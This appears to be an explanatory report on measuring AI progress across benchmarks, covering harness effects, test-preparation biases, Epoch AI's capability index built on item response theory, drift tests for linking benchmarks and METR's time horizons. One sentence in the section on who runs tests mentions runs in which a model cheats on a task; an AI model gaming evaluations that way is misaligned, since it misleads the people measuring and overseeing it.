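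OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism in July. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that suits its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the claim that memory was the obstacle.

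ARC Prize now reports both results. It defends the Standard harness as the fair way to compare developers and believes a future general AI should be able to manage under those conditions. Both scores are legitimate, but they should not be mixed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had published, between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement was still very large, but more than a third of the apparent gap came from the change of harness.

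Evidence from other benchmarks is mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. It also cites same-model gaps of 11 and 15 points on a related benchmark, and of nearly 48 points in the most extreme case. Because the paper argues for disclosure, its examples may be skewed toward large gaps.

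*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a much smaller harness effect in a planned experiment, which ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on all 642 of its tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The model and harness shares look tiny because they are measured against the variation in single successes and failures. If about half of the runs succeed, 0.3% means that harnesses' success rates typically differ from their average by about 3 percentage points, and 2.7% means that models' success rates differ from theirs by about 8. The harness had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens (pieces of text) per solved task in one harness as in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared three harnesses on investment-banking work. The choice of harness changed the running time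 considerably but the quality only modestly.

Three points may still be enough to reorder closely matched models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree when ranking the same models. Agreement would be 1 if the harness made no difference. It was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests reproducing research results, but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, which tests web browsing. The estimates are imprecise (the 0.15 could be anywhere from near 0 to 0.58), but no single allowance for the harness would fit both benchmarks.

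### Who ran the test

Developers and outside testers can get different scores for the same model. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI suspects that different settings caused the gap, but it notes that testers often do not publish their prompt and temperature, so outsiders cannot check.

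Even one developer's scores may not form a consistent series. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, lists how Anthropic changed its procedure on that test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used 489 of the 500 tasks and gave the model a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, up from five for Opus 4.5. A trend line through these scores would reflect changes in procedure as well as changes in the models.

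*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, finds that developers' own scores exceed the best open-source results by 2–4% and attributes the difference to better prompts, more computing power and choosing among candidate answers. Testers must also decide how to treat runs in which the model cheats, and that decision affects METR's time horizons.

### What an analyst can do

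The strictest remedy is to keep only scores from identical conditions, but this would remove much of the data. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks in its index, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. Ho and colleagues note that outside sources generally do not use the same harness for every model. Without these outside results, the benchmarks would have even fewer models in common. Identical conditions can also affect models unequally, since a model trained to rely on retained reasoning loses more performance in a harness that discards it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* therefore recommends running the same models in several harnesses and reporting how much the conclusions change, which an analyst who pools other people's results can rarely do.

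Epoch AI instead takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort and inference provider (the company whose servers run the model). This is meant to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Ho and colleagues also used the highest score when a model had results from several settings, such as different numbers of examples. They left out the many special harnesses for SWE-bench Verified because a model tuned for one benchmark would get an unrepresentative capability estimate.

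Taking each model's best result keeps a poor setting from lowering its score. But the best result may also be a lucky one, and this is more likely for models with more results. Suppose all of a model's settings are equally good and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of two runs will on average be 1.7 points too high, the best of five 3.5 points and the best of ten 4.6. A model from 2023 may have a single setting, while Astra has six levels of effort. If newer models generally have more results to choose from, the upward bias grows with release date and makes the trend too steep.

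Repeated runs reduce this problem. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. Averaging 16 runs would cut a standard deviation of 3 points to 0.75, and the best-of-five bias to under one point. Evaluators can also choose the best setting with one set of runs and take the score from a fresh set. Neither method is possible when a leaderboard publishes only one number. The best results on different benchmarks may also come from different settings, in which case no single version of the model achieved them all.

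A third approach is to treat every setting as a separate test-taker, so that Astra at low effort and Astra at maximum effort get separate capability estimates. The variant of Epoch AI's index with human test-takers does this for levels of thinking effort. This approach avoids choosing among a model's scores and shows how much extra thinking improves its capability estimate, but it leaves fewer scores for each estimate. If a model has six scores spread evenly over three settings, each setting has two, below the minimum of four that Epoch AI requires for a model. In that variant, only 6% of the table's cells contain a score, and extra assumptions are needed to relate one model's settings to each other.

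The analyst can also keep all the scores and estimate a correction for each condition. If several models have results in both harnesses, the analyst can use their average gain to adjust the scores of models that have results in only one. This works if the harness helps all models about equally. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separates the variation in scores on medical tasks into parts due to the model, the harness, repeated runs, and the interaction between model and harness. A large interaction means that some models gain much more than others from the same change, so a common correction will be wrong for most of them.

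Existing results suggest that the interaction between model and harness is often large. In the survey of agent design, GPT-4o's scores on software tasks ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, even though that range covers two models. On τ-bench, however, one harness was worst for all three models tested, which supports using the same correction for every model.

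ARC-AGI-3 offers a rough test of such a correction. In July, an analyst could have estimated the value of better memory from GPT-5.6 Sol, which gained 25 points, or 1.4 on the logit scale. Adding either amount to Astra's 62.7% at maximum effort predicts about 87%. With the better harness, Astra scored 98.6% at the same effort, so its gap to a perfect score was about a ninth of the predicted gap. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI used the public games and its own version of the harness, while ARC Prize used semi-private games. A correction from Astra's own results at one level of effort also would not carry over to another, since the better harness added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort.

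### Unequal preparation

Two models tested under identical conditions can have been trained very differently. Including the test's own questions in the training data is a recognised fault called contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied a legitimate practice that they call training on the test task. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose the mix of training text that gives the best benchmark scores. This prepares the model for the kind of question in the test without training it on the test questions themselves.

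They tested 56 base models, which developers had trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then fitted the equation

accuracy = *r* + *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*,

where *r* is the chance level, *C* is training compute, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise and *α* is how fast they rise. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

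Next they gave every model the same extra training, called fine-tuning, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or 600,000 mathematics problems. The advantage of newer models fell to half a percentage point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the extra training, presumably because newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

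Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found further evidence for this by changing the format of two benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Testers normally score both by checking which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the lead probably came from skill at multiple-choice tests.

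Unequal preparation for a test can seriously distort a trend over time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how far newer models had raised the best accuracy available at each level of compute. When all models received the same fine-tuning, that improvement shrank about sixfold. Fine-tuning also made scores easier to extrapolate. On MMLU, a straight line in the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in older models' scores before fine-tuning and 95% after. Accuracy also began to rise at about a twentieth of the compute after fine-tuning, so some emergent jumps came from lack of practice. Switching to a metric with partial credit did not remove the jump on MMLU.

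Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, proposed this adjustment for general use. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using that benchmark's own training questions, and compared how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed before and after. On average, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. Kendall's τ, which is that share minus the share put in opposite orders, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. After fine-tuning, a single number per model could account for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%.

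This supports the idea of a pooled score, because much of the disagreement between benchmarks seems to reflect preparation. But the models had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks with anomalies, such as over 20% of models failing to improve, which may have made the results look more consistent. They also acknowledge that fine-tuning is costly, that many newer benchmarks have no training questions and that some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. The method is therefore hard to apply to the leading models, whose progress forecasters most want to measure.

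Equal fine-tuning also changes what the score measures, from what users get without further training to what a model could do after practice, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. Learning to answer multiple-choice questions is of little practical use, but a model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may really be better at mathematics. A forecaster interested in usable abilities should not remove that gain.

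### Benchmarks that developers report

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of special preparation or selective reporting in their own data. They classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight major developers had published a score on it. To compare benchmarks of similar difficulty, they kept only those from 2024 or later, which left nine optimized-for benchmarks. They chose ten others that had results for many models. They then estimated each model's capability separately from each group. They put one benchmark in both groups so that the scales could be compared, and repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.

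Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report. Ho and colleagues put the average rate of progress for leading models at 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals 0.22 years of progress, or between two and three months. They describe it as a sixth of a year, or two months, which would fit the faster rate of 0.689 units a year that they estimate for the period after April 2024.

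To test whether chance could explain the difference, they split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each shared benchmark. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large from a random split, ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, so the difference is not statistically significant. But with so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect of this size. It would also miss preparation that raises scores in both groups. Such spillover is plausible, because Zhang's co-authors had earlier found that practice on MMLU-style questions also removed newer models' lead on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag.

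## Linking benchmarks through the models they share

When test conditions match, B and C, the two invented models that took both tests, show how much harder the hard test is. Ho and colleagues designed their Rosetta Stone model to extract this kind of information from a large table of real scores. Its central equation is

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

Each model has a single capability number across all benchmarks, and each benchmark has a single difficulty and slope for all models. The slope, which the invented example left out, determines how quickly scores rise around the 50% point, where capability equals difficulty. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work.

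Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on its index. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model at 140 on the index should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while a model at 150 should score 72% and 59%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models near its difficulty, but it is useful over a narrower range.

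### Solving the four-model table

Taking the logit of both sides of the equation removes the S-curve and leaves

logit(score) = slope × (capability − difficulty).

Suppose both tests have a slope of 1, and set the easy test's difficulty to 0. A model's capability is then its logit on the easy test.

| Model | Easy test | Logit | Hard test | Logit | Inferred capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | not taken | | 0 |
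| B | 73% | 1 | 12% | −2 | 1 |
| C | 88% | 2 | 27% | −1 | 2 |
| D | not taken | | 50% | 0 | 3 |

B's logit falls from 1 to −2 between the two tests, and C's from 2 to −1. Both fall by 3, so the hard test has a difficulty of 3. D scored 50% on it, and therefore D's capability is also 3. The four models are now in the right order and the right distance apart. The equation also recovers the two missing scores, 5% for A and 95% for D.

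The hand calculation assumed that the two slopes were equal, and the data support this, since C leads B by one logit on both tests. With two shared models, an analyst can work out both the difficulty and the slope of the hard test, but has no data left to check the answer, so an error in one score can change the estimates a lot. An error of six points would be unremarkable on a test of 50 questions. If B had scored 18% on the hard test instead of 12%, its logit there would be about −1.5, and C's lead would shrink to half a logit. The estimated slope would fall to 0.52, and the estimated difficulty would rise to 3.9. D's estimated capability would also rise to 3.9, nearly doubling its lead over C, even though the scores of C and D had not changed.

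Real models show similar drops. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning effort, scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam for an American mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath. The logits are 1.27 and −1.45, so FrontierMath would be 2.7 units harder if the slopes were equal. A reliable link needs many models, because one model's scores can't establish whether the slopes are equal or whether that model happens to be unusually weak at research-level problems.

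### Fitting the whole table

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to estimate 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. They fixed two of these 255 values by convention, leaving 253 unknowns, with about five scores per unknown. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. This takes a few seconds.

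They also add a small penalty for large values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes out the formula that the index used until Epoch AI changed its method. With *M* models and *B* benchmarks, the program minimises

sum of (predicted score − observed score)² + 0.1 / (*M* + 2*B* − 2) × *S*,

where *S* is the sum of the squares of all capabilities, difficulties and slopes. The penalty matters most when the scores alone would not settle a value. Without it, the estimated capability of a model with perfect scores would grow without limit, because a higher capability always brings the prediction slightly closer to 100%.

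The program uses no information about release dates, training compute or developers. Ho and colleagues found that the estimated capabilities of leading models rise fairly steadily over time, and that pattern comes from the scores. Their fit gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, o1 at high effort 2.28 and GPT-5 at high effort 2.65.

They tested the model's predictions with tenfold cross-validation, hiding a tenth of the scores at a time. The mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. That is small compared with the differences between early and recent models, but larger than many of the gaps between closely matched models. The model fit benchmarks with more data better. On average, its predictions explained 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than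 40.

### Why the scale needs an anchor

The scores determine only the relative positions of capabilities and difficulties. In the invented table, the four capabilities are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the two difficulties are 0 and 3, and both slopes are 1. Capabilities of 100, 110, 120 and 130, difficulties of 100 and 130, and slopes of 0.1 would give the same predicted scores. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, and multiplying those differences by ten has no effect on the scores if the slopes are divided by ten.

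Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by anchoring it to WinoGrande, a two-option test of common sense, setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. A model's capability is therefore the logit of its expected score on WinoGrande. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 corresponds to a score of 83%, and GPT-5's 2.65 to 93%.

Epoch AI's index instead sets its scale with two models, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the WinoGrande scale, the two are 0.84 units apart if we use the June 2024 Sonnet and GPT-5 at high effort, so one unit equals roughly 24 index points. Epoch AI calls the index's scale arbitrary and says it may revisit the two fixed values as new models and benchmarks arrive.

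Changing the anchor should only relabel the scale. When Ho and colleagues tried other benchmarks as anchors, the estimates did change, but very little. The penalty may be one reason, because it pulls values towards zero, so its effect depends on where zero is.

### How stable the estimates are

The choice of benchmarks could matter more than the choice of anchor. To test this, Ho and colleagues dropped some benchmarks at random, refitted their statistical model, and measured how fast the leading AI models had improved. They repeated this 100 times. The median rate was 0.54 capability units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

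This shows that no small group of benchmarks is responsible for the trend, but it can't show that the collection is representative. If the 38 benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues suspect, most random subsets will lean the same way and produce similarly skewed results.

They also tried including models with fewer results. This gave broadly the same picture, but with more outliers whose capability looked far too high or too low. The main analysis starts in 2023. Adding about 100 earlier scores lowered the yearly gain to 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.46. This is slightly below the range from the random subsets of benchmarks, so changing the starting date affected the result about as much as using an extreme random subset. Progress may have been slower before 2023, but the early values are also based on few scores.

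### From questions to whole benchmarks

The equation comes from item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. An "item" is a single question. In the most common version, the chance that a student answers it correctly is σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), with a separate slope and difficulty for each question. Testers can link two exams if some students take both or some questions appear in both.

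Ho and colleagues apply the same formula to a benchmark's average score because answers to individual questions are often unavailable. Earlier applications of item response theory to language models covered fewer benchmarks and a narrower range of difficulty. Using averages gives a longer record but loses information about individual questions.

Another problem is that an average of many logistic curves need not be a logistic curve. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy questions (difficulty 0) and hard ones (difficulty 6), all with a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 2 gets 88% of the easy questions and 2% of the hard ones right, so it scores 45%. A model with a capability of 4 gets 98% and 12%, so it scores 55%. The score rises by only 10 points because the weaker model already gets most of the easy questions right and the stronger one still misses most of the hard ones.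 A single logistic curve has no such plateau halfway up, so fitting one to this benchmark would give a shallow slope and misjudge models in the middle.

Least squares also gives every average equal weight, although an average over MMLU's thousands of questions is far more precise than an average over a few dozen.

There is some evidence that models can rank differently when they are compared on individual questions rather than benchmark averages. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a capability scale from benchmark averages and compared it with item response models fitted to the individual questions of five benchmarks. The median rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.73, but the correlation on chess puzzles was only 0.10. Some disagreement is expected, because skill at one subject isn't the same as general capability. But the chess result shows that the pooled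 scale can provide almost no information about which models are better at a particular benchmark.

### How Epoch AI computes its index

The current Epoch Capabilities Index covers 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models, according to Epoch AI. It keeps Ho and colleagues' equation but estimates it differently. Epoch AI rescales the scores, takes each model's best result on each benchmark, and then uses Bayesian statistics to find the range of values consistent with the data, instead of a single best fit.

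This requires an explicit assumption about how far a score may fall from its expected value. Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, which produces values between 0 and 1, and sets

standard deviation = 2*s* · √(*μ*(1 − *μ*)),

where *μ* is the expected score and *s* is the benchmark's noise level, estimated separately for each benchmark. If *s* is 0.1, a model with an expected score of 50% will typically land within 10 points of it. At an expected 90% the standard deviation is 6 points, and at 99% it is 2. A benchmark with erratic results gets a higher *s* and therefore less influence, which partly answers the complaint that least squares treats all scores alike.

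Bayesian estimation also needs a prior, which describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. For capability and difficulty, Epoch AI makes every value in a very wide range equally likely. For slopes and noise levels, the prior shares information across benchmarks, so a benchmark with few results gets values near the typical ones unless its data support different ones. A computer then draws many complete solutions, each with a value for every model and benchmark. Epoch AI converts each solution to the index scale and reports each model's average across the solutions, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

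These intervals are easier to interpret than the error bars in the original paper. Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability until the total error of the fit had grown by 5%, and drew the bar to that point. The bar shows how sensitive the fit is to that model's capability, but does not correspond to a definite probability.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because every solution puts them at exactly 130 and 150. Epoch AI notes that all other intervals describe a model's position relative to these two. An error in the estimated distance between them affects models well above GPT-5 the most. If the true distance were 10% shorter than estimated, a model at 155 would move up by about half a point and a model at 170 by more than two, even if nothing else changed.

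The capability of top models is also hard to estimate because they score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks. The table below shows the approximate standard error, in index points, of a capability estimate based on one score. It uses the two real slopes from above and assumes a noise level of 0.1 for both benchmarks.

| Position of the model | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
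| At the benchmark's difficulty | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 20 points above it | 7.9 | 6.7 |

ARC-AGI measures a model much more precisely than WeirdML does when the model's capability is near ARC-AGI's difficulty. A model 20 index points above that difficulty should score 98.5%, and another index point would add only 0.3 percentage points to its score. WeirdML loses less precision at that level because its curve is still rising. Ten such scores, with independent errors of 7 index points each, would estimate a top model's capability with a standard error of 2.2 points, or a 90% interval of almost 4 points on either side.

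In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first in the index with 161 points, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 160. A one-point lead would be well within an interval of that width. Anthropic had the same problem with its own version of the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, explains that most of the benchmarks were below the model's level, which made the model's score more uncertain.

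Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for single domains. For mathematics and software engineering, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using the benchmarks from that domain. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so for that domain Epoch AI added 34 and re-estimated everything with the older least-squares method. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a value on the cybersecurity index but not on the general one.

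### Linking through ten chosen benchmarks

When an analyst fits the whole table at once, every benchmark helps to connect old models to new ones, even benchmarks with few or doubtful results. Zhu used a more selective method to build a capability scale, which was needed to measure how fast the price of AI services had fallen after adjusting for quality improvements. Zhu's data, from Epoch AI's collection, contained 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks.

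Zhu first chose benchmarks that could link models released before 1 July 2024 to those released after it. Each benchmark needed at least ten scores from each group. To exclude saturated benchmarks, Zhu also required the later models' scores to have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points. Ten qualified: ARC Challenge, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MATH Level 5, METR's time horizons, MMLU, OTIS Mock AIME, WeirdML and WinoGrande. Zhu calls all ten "anchors", but only GPQA Diamond fixes the zero and unit of the scale.

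The estimation then has two stages. The first uses only the ten linking benchmarks and the 480 models that have scores on them. The second holds the difficulties and slopes of those ten benchmarks fixed and estimates everything else. This keeps a new benchmark with only a handful of results from distorting the connection between old and new models. But any fault in the ten linking benchmarks also affects the rest of the scale.

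Zhu also fits the logits of the scores instead of the scores. Logits change fastest near 0% and 100%, so predicting 98% when the score is 99% is an error about 18 times as large as predicting 50% when it is 51%, and about 300 times as large once squared. Ho and colleagues count the two errors equally.

Zhu's standard errors are smallest for the most capable models, falling from a median of 0.187 in the lowest fifth to 0.084 in the highest, whereas Anthropic's uncertainty grew for the most capable models. Zhu attributes the smaller errors to leading models taking more tests. But they are also partly due to the method's assumption that logits are equally noisy everywhere. Under that assumption, a score of 98% is as informative about capability as a score of 50%. Zhu acknowledges that the method therefore cannot detect saturation.

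### Testing the links for drift

A linking benchmark works only if its difficulty stays the same for old and new models. If its questions leak into training data, newer models will score higher on it than their capability warrants. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, and they test exams for questions that favour one group of students over another of equal ability.

Zhu's test adds a term to the equation:

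logit(score) = slope × (capability − difficulty − shift),

where the shift applies only to one group of models, such as those released in a certain year. If a shift makes the predictions significantly better, the benchmark has not treated the groups alike. Scores near a ceiling can produce a false shift, because large differences in capability turn into small differences in score there. Zhu therefore allows each benchmark's curve to bend before testing.

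The main test was meant to compare models released before a benchmark was published with those released after, since only the later ones could have trained on its questions. Seven of the ten linking benchmarks are older than nearly every model in the data, so they had no earlier group. The other three, WeirdML, OTIS Mock AIME and METR's time horizons, all showed a shift.

A second test grouped the models by year of release and could examine nine benchmarks. It found shifts in six of them: MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC Challenge, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag and GSM8K. Leaked questions are one possible cause, but models from different years differ in other ways too. Five of the six benchmarks are normally multiple-choice, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' work suggests that practice with multiple-choice questions could be another explanation.

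The test can also miss drift. It estimates capability from the same benchmarks it examines, so it can detect only that a benchmark has become easier relative to the others. If all ten had become easier by the same amount, the scale would show a rise in capability and the test would detect no drift.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six benchmarks. The ranking of 496 models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but the distances between models did. This affected the price index, which depends on how much more a model costs for each additional unit of capability. When the capability estimates were taken at face value, quality-adjusted prices fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.89 a year with all ten links and 0.38 without the six. A more cautious treatment of measurement error gave rates of 0.51 and 0.34, a difference that was not statistically significant.

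A near-perfect rank correlation is therefore weak support for a trend. Capabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the same ranking as 0, 1, 2 and 9, but a forecaster would draw very different lines through them. Zhu's results also offer some reassurance, because the overall gain relative to the spread of the models was similar with and without the six links. The average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations over the 18 months with all ten links and by 1.55 without the six. The main change was in the relationship between prices and capability.

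### Where the links fail

In the hand-worked example, one wrong score distorted a link that depended on two models. A table with many scores can still contain such weak links. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's internal version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly private ones, but few scores connect them to the public data. Its values are therefore not directly comparable with the public ones. If two groups of models had no models or benchmarks in common, an analyst could move one group up or down the scale by any amount without making any prediction worse.

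Long records depend on chains of links, and errors build up along the chain. If very old and very new models are connected through four links, each with an independent error of 0.2 units, the measured distance between them has an error of 0.4 units. At Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.55 units a year, that is nearly nine months of progress.

Analysts can compensate for missing scores by making further assumptions. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* has about six scores for the average model, and it uses a prior that each new release in a model family, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the one before. The data can outweigh this assumption, but where scores are sparse, some of the upward trend comes from the assumption itself. This does not happen in Epoch AI's own index.

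Selective reporting causes a subtler problem, because it can lower the estimated capability of a model that was reported honestly. Suppose the developers of B and C publish their results on the hard test only after a lucky run that raises each logit by half a unit, to 18% and 38%. The hard test now appears to be 2.5 units harder than the easy one instead of 3. D, which an independent laboratory tested fairly, still scores 50%, but its estimated capability drops from 3 to 2.5. The estimates for B and C don't change, because the lower difficulty estimate offsets their inflated scores.

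Epoch AI accepts that developers may publish flattering results selectively, and counters this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report results whether good or bad. It relies on developers' scores mostly for old benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, so the remaining risk mostly affects the link between early and recent models. Zhu likewise found that developers had reported 40% of the scores on the ten linking benchmarks, compared with 19% on the others.

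A new benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate when all models score close to zero on it. Suppose the best model has a capability of 3 and scores 2%, while the others score about zero. The benchmark's difficulty is 6.9 if the slope is 1, 4.9 if it is 2, and 10.8 if it is 0.5. Nobody can estimate the slope until some models reach the steep part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. It put the difficulty of several far above the capability of the best models of late 2025. One of the hardest was FrontierMath Tier 4, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 88% the following June. That score is consistent with an overestimate, though models also improved quickly in those months and Epoch AI had corrected the benchmark's faulty problems.

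As better models score higher on such a benchmark, its estimated difficulty changes, and so do the estimated capabilities of the models that have taken it, even if no new benchmark is added. Suppose a new model scores 95% on the easy invented test and 73% on the hard one. Its logit is only 1.95 lower on the hard test. Averaging this with the two drops of 3 gives the hard test an estimated difficulty of 2.65, and D's estimated capability falls from 3 to 2.65 although nobody has tested D again.

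Changes in the real fit have been smaller. When Ho and colleagues added the scores from before 2023, GPT-5 went from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4 from 1.60 to 1.62, so the gap between them shrank by about 6%. Shifts of this size hardly matter for describing progress in general, but they can make a forecast based on one version of the index look slightly better or worse when judged by a later version. A fair check therefore needs a dated copy of the original values as well as the new ones.

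## Linking tasks through the time people need for them

METR's time horizon avoids this kind of revision because each task's difficulty, defined as the time a skilled person needs to finish it, is fixed before any model attempts the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to put 170 tasks from three suites with different scoring rules on one scale.

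The shortest 66 tasks take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the person picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours.

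### From working times to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues gathered more than 800 human attempts at the tasks, totalling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, they used contractors with an average of about five years' experience. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight than the ordinary average to the few people who take far longer than the rest. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. For 21 tasks, they had to estimate the length themselves.

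They then turned graded results into passes and failures. A model passes a graded HCAST task if it reaches the same target the human testers were aiming for. RE-Bench testers had no target and did as well as they could in eight hours, so the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A pass therefore means slightly different things in the two suites, because everyone whose time counts towards the length of an HCAST task passed it, while many of the people whose scores were averaged for RE-Bench must have scored below the pass mark.

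Some tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, are variations on one another, and a large family of them could dominate the result. Each task in a family of *n* therefore has a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of nine has a total weight of three instead of nine.

Each model attempts each task about eight times. A program then fits a logistic curve to that model's results:

probability of success = σ(*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)).

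Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

An invented model shows how to read off the horizons:

| Time people need | Success rate | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 1.39 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 0 |
| 4 hours | 20% | −1.39 |

Each row is four times as long as the one before, and the logit drops by 1.39, which is ln 4. The slope is therefore 1. The model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. In general,

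80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

With a slope of 0.6, a model with the same one-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 6 minutes. Real results rarely fall exactly on such a curve, so the program finds the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Kwa and colleagues got a 50% horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 39 minutes for o1. For the models they tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

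A one-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not the time a model spends on it. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, according to METR. METR would also count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

The method cannot measure horizons at much higher success rates. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every 99% horizon would be zero.

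### Difficulty that does not depend on other models

The equation closely resembles the one Ho and colleagues use to link benchmarks, with ln *h* as the capability and ln *t* as the difficulty. Ho and colleagues have to estimate difficulties from the models' scores, while METR knows them in advance. That leaves only two unknowns per model, and the program can fit each model separately, so a new model's results can't change an old model's horizon. The scale also needs no anchor, because its unit is an hour of human work.

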